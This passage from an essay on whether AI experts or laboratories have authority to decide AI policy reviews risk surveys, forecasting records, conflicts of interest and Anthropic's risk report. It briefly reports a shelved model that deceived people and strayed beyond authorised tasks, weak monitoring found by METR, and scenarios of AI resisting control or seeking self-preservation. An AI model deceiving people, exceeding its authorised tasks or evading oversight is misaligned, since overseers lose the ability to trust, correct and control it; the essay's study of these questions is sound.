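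Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these numbers to justify restricting AI development. They apply a test much like Estlund's and put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because reasonable people can reject the beliefs behind those restrictions.

A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say restrictions would probably increase the risk, and it is hard to see how they can know that if nobody can estimate it. The *C*/*L* rule makes the reply more precise. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as a halt that would prevent it. If it lets development continue because it expects this to do more good than harm, it is treating the probability of catastrophe as less than 2 per cent, even if it never writes that number down.

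A government can't easily avoid estimating the risk by treating freedom as the default, since developers and the people they endanger can both appeal to freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor's more practical answer is to choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. In the rule, such policies have a low *C*. If a measure costs a ten-thousandth of what it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.01 per cent, so ministers who disagree widely about the danger can still agree on it. The choice is harder when low-cost measures aren't enough. The same reader asked whether policies should also work well if the risk is high.

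Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. This is as much a problem for *r* as for *p*, and it affects both opponents and supporters of a halt.

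By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Rishi Bommasani, were calling advanced AI a transformative technology and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to measure progress towards it for early warning. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. They grant that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, but want resilience to become central to society's defences.

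They also hold that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. This is a forecast about institutions, and expertise in computer science doesn't establish it. They attribute the opposite forecast, that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, to many AI companies' chief executives, and expertise in building models doesn't establish that one either. Much of the evidence that could help decide between the two forecasts is in hospitals, firms and government departments, where the people who know most about how quickly things change have usually never trained a model.

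## How far experts on AI risk disagree

Computer scientists also disagree widely about the danger. Roman Yampolskiy, who has studied AI safety for more than a decade, puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). An existential catastrophe is human extinction or something comparably permanent, such as people losing control of their future. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). In September 2026, Paul Christiano of Anthropic said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top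 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Journalists tend to quote people with striking opinions, so a few quotes can't show how common each opinion is. Surveys show this better, though their results are easy to misread.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of AI researchers that the group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and paid those who replied. According to its *FAQ*, 2,778 took part, or 15 per cent. One question was how likely AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of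 16.2 per cent.

The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large figures. One of the two ministers in the earlier example would halt AI development only if the risk was above 10 per cent. She would carry on if her advisers reported the median and halt if they reported the mean, although both numbers come from the same replies.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey sent in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) or the effect on jobs (7). In reply to another question, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

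O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. The 3 per cent figure for existential risk is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they counted worries about "alignment and control", another 4 per cent, separately. A researcher can also worry most about misinformation and still think that extinction is possible.

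O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and unsure their opinions are. AI Impacts objects that only 4 per cent of the people O'Donovan's team invited were included in the results. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that matches the number who started the survey, not the number whose answers they analysed. With so few replies, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't.

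AI Impacts has two good reasons to doubt that worried people produced its median of 5 per cent. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not risk. The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Field himself ran a much smaller survey to look for the reasons behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. In his detailed results, 63 per cent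 had never heard of it or knew only the name, but in his summary he writes that only 21 per cent had heard of it.

The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Asked whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But some people thought the risks were both a reason for concern and overstated. Of the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

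The highest estimates come from people who work on the problem full time. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent.

### Why the figures don't line up

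These results are not directly comparable, because the 3 per cent is the share of researchers who are worried, while the 5 per cent is the probability that the typical researcher gives, which safety leaders put five times as high. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity but worries more about misinformation fits both of the first two results.

The safety leaders' 25 per cent covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI alone and set no deadline. "Disempowerment" is also vague. One of the leaders put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

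The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee replied that specialists were probably less easily swayed, since most had already formed a view. That seems likely, but nobody in the discussion knew how much less the wording affected specialists.

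Estimates also depend on who chooses to take part. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI risk put a version of the 2023 question to their audience, the average answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, but it also answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had improved a great deal. Nobody can tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from each.

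The surveys are old enough that they may not reflect what researchers think now. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have moved since 2023, but this result is about policy, and a researcher who puts the risk at 2 per cent could favour slowing or stopping as consistently as one who puts it at 50 per cent.

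### What forecasters say after more thought

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people work on their forecasts. Of these, 89 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related dangers. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events over short periods. Participants exchanged arguments, revised their estimates, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

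The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the median superforecaster. Few people changed their minds. The two groups differed most over AI. The 29 AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two sides worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

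The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the median specialist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. To qualify, AI would have to outperform strong professionals at nearly all the economically useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median date for this, if it happens at all, as 2050 among the specialists and 2047 among the superforecasters. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 per cent success, by 2028, while the specialists expected this by 2030.

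In 2022 the superforecasters were more skeptical than the specialists. Among panel members who forecast AI's impact in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their estimates, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the specialists. The two groups' views on the pace of progress have therefore largely converged.

The panel's next round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. According to its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median specialist saw a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if it progressed slowly until 2030 and remained an assistant to human workers. The figure rose to 10 per cent if progress was rapid, so that AI matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical tasks.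 For a much smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the superforecasters gave a probability of 70 per cent and the specialists 62 per cent.

Superforecasters expect AI to advance as fast as specialists expect it to, and they are at least as likely to predict a serious accident, so they aren't simply people who expect less to go wrong. The newer figures still leave out one of the outcomes that worry people most, because an AI that took control would count as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity.

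### Whether a good record picks out the better judge

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the accuracy of groups in the 2022 tournament, using the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If some experts had clearly predicted AI better than others, the public might have a reason to trust them about the danger too.

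This near-tie covers all subjects, and the specialists did better on AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The specialists had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7 per cent.

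That advantage is real but small. The four results aren't independent, because the same burst of progress produced all of them. The specialists also expected faster progress in other technologies. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may just tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

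Both groups also did worse than a simple rule that extended existing trends, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd reckons that anyone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

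The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had expected this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

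Todd's comparison is informal, and he chose which forecasts to score. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look perceptive in a period when progress sped up. But his ranking agrees with the tournament's results on AI, so it probably isn't an accident. If a good record of predicting AI's abilities conferred authority, the heads of AI companies, who also have the most money at stake, would have the best claim to it.

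Predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting how it will affect people. Todd notes that most forecasters, including many who badly underestimated the technology, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. In the tournament, the people who were most accurate on short-range questions were about as worried about extinction as the others. The most and least worried participants also made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range questions, so the outcomes could do little to show which side was right.

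A record on capabilities is still some evidence about risk, and the panel's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If slow AI progress carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and rapid progress a 10 per cent risk, someone who thinks slow progress is 80 per cent likely and rapid progress 20 per cent likely should put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent. If recent events persuade him that the chance of rapid progress is 80 per cent, his estimate should rise to 8.4 per cent. Being badly wrong about speed would have made his first estimate too low by a factor of a little more than two.

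That can't explain why LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree so much. Most of their disagreement must come from other beliefs, such as whether very capable systems will resist control and whether anyone will stop them in time. Some of the panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died. Predicting test scores doesn't give anyone a track record in predicting how governments will react.

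### Opposite orders from the same principle

If superior knowledge gave people a right to decide for everyone, experts who disagree could issue contradictory orders. Yampolskiy and LeCun both know far more about AI than most legislators. Yampolskiy could order the world to stop developing it, and LeCun could order it to continue, since a halt would give up AI's benefits for nothing if the danger is negligible. Neither has asked for this power, but both would have it, and a developer could not obey them both. The principle would therefore give nobody a reason either to stop or to continue.

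A defender of the principle could answer that authority belongs only to the expert who is right, because nobody can know something false. But a legislator would have to work out how dangerous AI is before picking that expert, and Viehoff's identifiability condition rules out authority that depends on settling that question first. The answer also wouldn't restrain anyone, since a mistaken laboratory would be just as sure that it knew.

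The defender could instead rank the experts and give authority to the best group. The two ministers, with their thresholds of 10 and 2 per cent, would both carry on if they had to accept the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. With the AI authors' 5 per cent, only the minister with the 2 per cent threshold would halt. Both would halt if they took the safety leaders' 25 per cent as a figure for AI. Whoever chooses which group counts as the experts would therefore largely decide what to do about AI, and could claim only to be following the science.

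Some kinds of authority survive disagreement among qualified people. Two judges may read the same law in opposite ways, and each can still bind the people in her own court because a legal system gave her the case, not because she understands the law better than her colleague. Someone whose only claim to authority is knowledge has no other basis for it when an equally knowledgeable person disagrees.

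The argument from disagreement is weaker where experts agree, and how far they disagree varies with the question. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more doubtful than people at frontier laboratories that progress would become explosive. If experts ever agreed about catastrophe as closely as climatologists do about warming, giving authority to those who know most would no longer produce opposite orders, but Estlund's objection that being right doesn't make anyone the boss would still apply.

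### Counting only the safety specialists

Perhaps LeCun shouldn't count as an expert on AI risk. Designing neural networks is different from studying how they might escape control, just as designing car engines is different from studying the climate. On this view, the worried specialists are the ones who have read the arguments about risk. Field's results give this view some support, because many of the people he surveyed barely knew the arguments that safety researchers find most convincing.

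But people who are already worried about AI risk are also more likely to study it, as the demographic objection suggests. Worried people developed much of the vocabulary that Field tested people on, so knowing it is partly a sign of having joined their group.

There is evidence of such selection among AI specialists. About 42 per cent of the specialists in the 2022 tournament had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated preventing extinction as a priority. Specialists also dropped out much more often (51 per cent against 19), so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. The 59 safety leaders, too, had chosen to attend an event about existential risk.

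Selection can't be the whole explanation. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after decades of building neural networks, so worry about extinction isn't what drew them into the field. Researchers who told AI Impacts that they had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. It is harder to explain why specialists give much higher estimates. They may have learned something or been more worried to begin with.

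The tournament partly tested whether specialists were worried because of arguments that other people hadn't heard. If they were, superforecasters who spent months hearing those arguments should have moved towards the specialists' views, and mostly they didn't. However, several participants blamed the format. They had argued in written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and lost interest. It would be more informative to ask young researchers for their estimates of the risk before they choose a specialism and again several years later.

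Even if only safety specialists had authority, they would not agree on one policy. A quarter of the 59 leaders put the risk at 14 per cent or less, and another quarter at 50 per cent or more. Nearly all of their estimates are high enough for both ministers to vote for a halt, but specialists who accept such estimates respond very differently. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while Nanda and Christiano work for companies that are building it.

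### Disagreement as a reason for caution

Another reply is that nobody can tell which experts are right, and that this is itself a reason to slow down. Suppose the minister with the 2 per cent threshold thinks there is a one in ten chance that the concerned side's estimate of 20 per cent is correct, and a nine in ten chance that the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is. His own estimate should then be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.12, or about 2.1 per cent. If a halt would remove the danger, he should vote for one, even though he thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right.

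This is a good answer to anyone who says governments can ignore the danger until experts agree. AI Impacts makes a similar but more modest point. Its respondents' guesses may be unreliable, but they show that some people in the field are worried, and they are a reason to investigate the danger seriously.

This arithmetic is easy to abuse, though. If the minister gives Yampolskiy's 99 per cent the same one-in-ten chance of being right, the minister's own estimate rises to about 10 per cent, so a campaigner could gain influence just by naming a bigger number. To prevent that, the minister again has to choose which experts deserve any weight. People who expect enormous benefits from AI can use the same reasoning, since a one-in-ten chance that AI would save hundreds of millions of lives makes delay look reckless. Some experts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, also think restrictions would probably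 increase the risk, so a minister who wants to be cautious first has to work out which option is the cautious one.

Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't support a laboratory's claim to a right to decide. Its premise is that nobody can tell who is right, so a laboratory that relies on it can no longer say that it should decide because it knows best. The argument also gives engineers no special role, since ministers and voters can do the averaging just as well.

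The case for caution is easier to accept when it calls for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate halt. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. People with very different estimates of the danger could sign because they were asking for an option that somebody might later use. One signatory, the AI researcher Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

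## Experts who have a stake and hold the evidence

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for the companies they want to be able to slow down, and many presumably own shares in those companies. An interested expert is anyone who stands to gain money, power or status from being believed, but it isn't obvious whether these employees would gain or lose from an international slowdown. It would delay their companies' revenue, but it might also keep newer competitors from catching up.

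These experts also know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't check, which makes the experts' interests matter more. Outsiders could judge the evidence regardless of who supplied it if they could see it, and they could more safely take the experts' word if the experts had nothing to gain.

### Who gains from being believed

A frontier laboratory profits both from the belief that AI is powerful and from the belief that its own models are safe enough to buy. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies preparing share offerings that could break records. They were trying to convince Wall Street that they were sound, fast-growing businesses while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin,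 a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. One concerns the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only if it keeps selling AI.

Some warnings directly help to sell products. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Microsoft sells a lot of security software, so it would gain from that warning even if the attacks never came.

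Competitors have stakes too, whether they play the danger down or up. LeCun spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left to start a company that takes a different approach to AI from the leading laboratories. He would probably find it harder to raise money if investors thought those laboratories were about to build a superintelligence. In March 2023, Elon Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

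Safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and their staff would lose standing if the danger turned out to be small. But some of them also need laboratories to let them test unreleased models, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism of those laboratories.

Governments can gain power over companies by persuading people that AI is dangerous, and money and secrecy for their own programmes by persuading people that a foreign rival is ahead. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness in encryption while few people know about it. VandeHei reports that the American administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and that its reasons for keeping this heavier regulation quiet are not entirely clear.

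Scientists outside the laboratories come closest to having no special stake. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a catastrophe would harm them as it would harm everyone, while they would gain much less than laboratory employees from faster progress. But they usually can't see the evidence. (Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and depends on laboratories for access.)

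### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself instead of the public. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later, LeCun told an American senator who had reacted to one of Anthropic's reports, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said they wanted regulation to eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

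A large laboratory could benefit from frightening people if their fear leads to safety rules, because such rules often cost about the same whatever the size of the company. If complying cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $40 million would pay half.

Amodei replied to the charge that autumn by pointing out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier model safety. The law puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply answers the simplest version of the charge well, because the law largely spares small companies, but it is weaker against LeCun's, since large companies also release open models.

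By October 2026, a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress had leaked. Calvin objected that it would override much of the states' AI law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill. Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, while Calvin thought the company wanted regulation that would seldom stop it. Both could be right, because a leading company would benefit most from rules that burden its competitors but rarely restrict it.

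In November, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if it could not show its models were safe enough.

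This charge of inconsistency doesn't show that the warnings are false, just as a doctor who smokes may be right about cigarettes. But conduct can be evidence of belief, and one might expect Anthropic's leaders not to race towards self-improving AI if they thought it very dangerous. Amodei's explanation for years has been that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Someone who believed both the warnings and this theory would race, but so would someone who only wanted to get rich, so the racing is weak evidence either way about whether Anthropic believes its own warnings.

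### How much a motive should count

An expert's motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false, though people often reason as if it did. Suppose a minister at first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain danger is real. An interested expert would warn about it 80 per cent of the time if it was real and 60 per cent of the time if it wasn't, because warnings bring her money or influence. If she warns, the minister should raise his estimate to about 13 per cent.

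Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and she warns in 80 of them. It is not real in the other 900, and she warns in 540 of those. She is right in 80 of her 620 warnings, so the minister should now put the chance that the danger is real at 80/620, or about 13 per cent.

Another expert is just as good at spotting a real danger but has nothing to gain, and she raises a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time. She would give 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so her warning should raise the minister's estimate to 80/170, or about 47 per cent.

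As in Goldman's example of the two researchers, the strength of a warning as evidence depends on how many times more likely the expert is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. That ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, for the expert with a stake and 80/10, or 8, for the expert without one.

A warning from an expert with a stake is weak evidence of danger, but it still raises the estimated risk. It would lower the estimate only if she were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and a motive to exaggerate does not have that effect. A minister who cuts his estimate to zero because the expert owns shares makes a bigger mistake than one who ignores her warning and leaves his estimate unchanged.

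A developer's stake also weakens its reassurances. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of carrying a high risk, and its developer would call the risk low 95 per cent of the time if it was low and 70 per cent of the time if it was high. The developer's assurance would then lower the chance of high risk only to about 7.6 per cent. An assessor who called the risk low just as often when it was low, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was high, would lower that chance to about 2.3 per cent. Anthropic's readers therefore have reason to discount both its general warnings about AI and its assurances about its own models.

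A stake affects how much weight to give someone's word, but not how much to give evidence that other people can examine. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys and signed chosen messages. Anthropic had an obvious interest in advertising its model's abilities, but people who ran the code could judge the result without considering that interest.

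### What a costly act proves

A company can also back its words by giving something up. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's head of safety as saying that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

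A costly act is convincing only if companies with nothing to worry about would seldom do it. Suppose OpenAI would shelve a badly behaved model 40 per cent of the time and a well-behaved one 5 per cent of the time. The ratio is 8 again, and shelving Astra should raise someone's estimate of the chance that it behaved badly from 10 per cent to 47 per cent. But if OpenAI had a better model almost ready and would have shelved a well-behaved one 30 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 1.3, and the estimate rises to 13 per cent.

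OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay may have cost the company less than it seemed to in September. But a company that dropped a model for commercial reasons could have given a more flattering explanation than deception. The decision is probably good evidence that this model failed its tests. It is much weaker evidence about human extinction, and it doesn't entitle OpenAI to decide for anyone else.

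Amodei gave Calvin a list of acts from the past year that he said had been costly to Anthropic and good for safety, including its refusal to give way in the Pentagon dispute. Some are stronger evidence of concern about safety than others. Anthropic filters requests about biology so aggressively that it presumably annoys paying customers, and this filtering is hard to explain unless the company thinks someone might use Claude to make a weapon. Its support for export controls on AI chips is weaker evidence, because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund is expensive, but it also earns goodwill shortly before a share offering. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on the list were costly, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

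A company's promises are weaker evidence if it can take them back. Anthropic's commitments to pause barely constrained it while its models were far from the danger that would have triggered them. When it dropped them, it broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions, as Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and he may be right that the old policy was unworkable. But outsiders should now give less weight to any new promise that Anthropic alone can revise.

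### Distrusting one's own conclusion

What experts stand to gain can bias their judgment even when they are sincere. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* is the best-known version of this argument in the AI safety community. He wrote it long before he wrote about pivotal acts.

He argues that humans evolved to believe they would use power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves once they had it. Young revolutionaries sincerely think they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, then become corrupt themselves without having planned to. He compares the human mind to a computer with corrupted hardware. Thinking that seizing power would be best for everyone isn't much evidence that it would be, because many people who were wrong would think so too.

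People who conclude that they should take charge should treat that conclusion as testimony from a witness with a stake in the outcome. If someone would reach it 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false, reaching it should only slightly raise their confidence that it is true.

Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so *would* benefit the tribe. He writes "would" rather than "seems that it would" because people would otherwise reply that in their case it doesn't just seem so. If a philosopher asked him to imagine knowing for certain that killing one innocent person was the only way to save five, he would answer, "I can't occupy the epistemic state you want me to imagine." He says an artificial mind that power could not corrupt might be right to kill the one, but he refuses to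 extend that answer to himself.

The argument depends only on the observation that people who take power for the common good are wrong about themselves much more often than they expect. It doesn't depend on his account of evolution, which is speculative.

A laboratory that decided to disable its rivals would have reached the kind of conclusion that Yudkowsky had told people to distrust. This is awkward for believers in pivotal acts, even though he could say that *AGI Ruin* describes what survival would take without urging any particular group to do it, and that stopping a catastrophe is not the same as ruling.

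A company that keeps building AI should be suspicious of its own reasons for doing so. Anthropic holds that the world is safer if Anthropic stays at the frontier, which is also the best outcome for its shareholders. The claim may be true, but the company's employees have reason to ask whether they would have noticed if it were false.

Inaction can be self-serving too. An engineer could go to prison for sabotaging a rival or lose a fortune in shares by resigning in protest, so she also has a stake in concluding that she should keep quiet and carry on. Yudkowsky's argument can't show which of her conclusions is right, but it gives her a strong reason to have people who don't share her stake examine her reasoning before she acts on it. They need to see her evidence to do that.

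### What METR saw and the public did not

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic also had a fuller internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for METR and assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

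Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July had been low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A report of "low" risk is only slightly reassuring if the assessor might well have reported the same when the risk was higher. In the earlier example, the developer's word moved the estimate only from 10 to 7.6 per cent for this reason.

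The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scientist who read only the public report would have been too reassured, however careful and skilled she was. She can learn from METR's review that the missing examples matter, but she still can't judge them herself.

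### Whether holding the evidence gives a right to decide

Viehoff's identifiability condition counts against any argument that only a laboratory is fit to decide because nobody else can see the evidence. The less people can check, the less able they are to tell whether the laboratory has found something, is mistaken or is bluffing, and the less reason they have to obey it. Bhatia's argument also implies that if secrecy did strengthen the laboratory's claim, the laboratory would have a reason not to publish.

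Exclusive evidence more plausibly gives experts a duty to share it than a right to govern. Suppose an engineer is the only person who has inspected a dam, and she finds that it is cracking. She has a duty to tell the people who live in the valley below, because they can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, but her knowledge doesn't give her a right to govern them. If she works for the company that owns the dam, its interest in keeping quiet is another reason for her to tell them.

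Information about AI risk can itself help people cause harm, unlike a warning to villagers about a crack in the dam. For example, publishing a way to break encryption or make a pathogen more lethal helps anyone who wants to use it.

### The encryption findings

Anthropic had less reason to be secretive about HAWK, because nobody was using it to protect anything. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the American government later in 2026 were in encryption that the internet already relied on.

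On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's 2026 article *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*. Both descriptions can be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but nobody outside could tell which to emphasise. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, said such a warning from the NSA was quite rare (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

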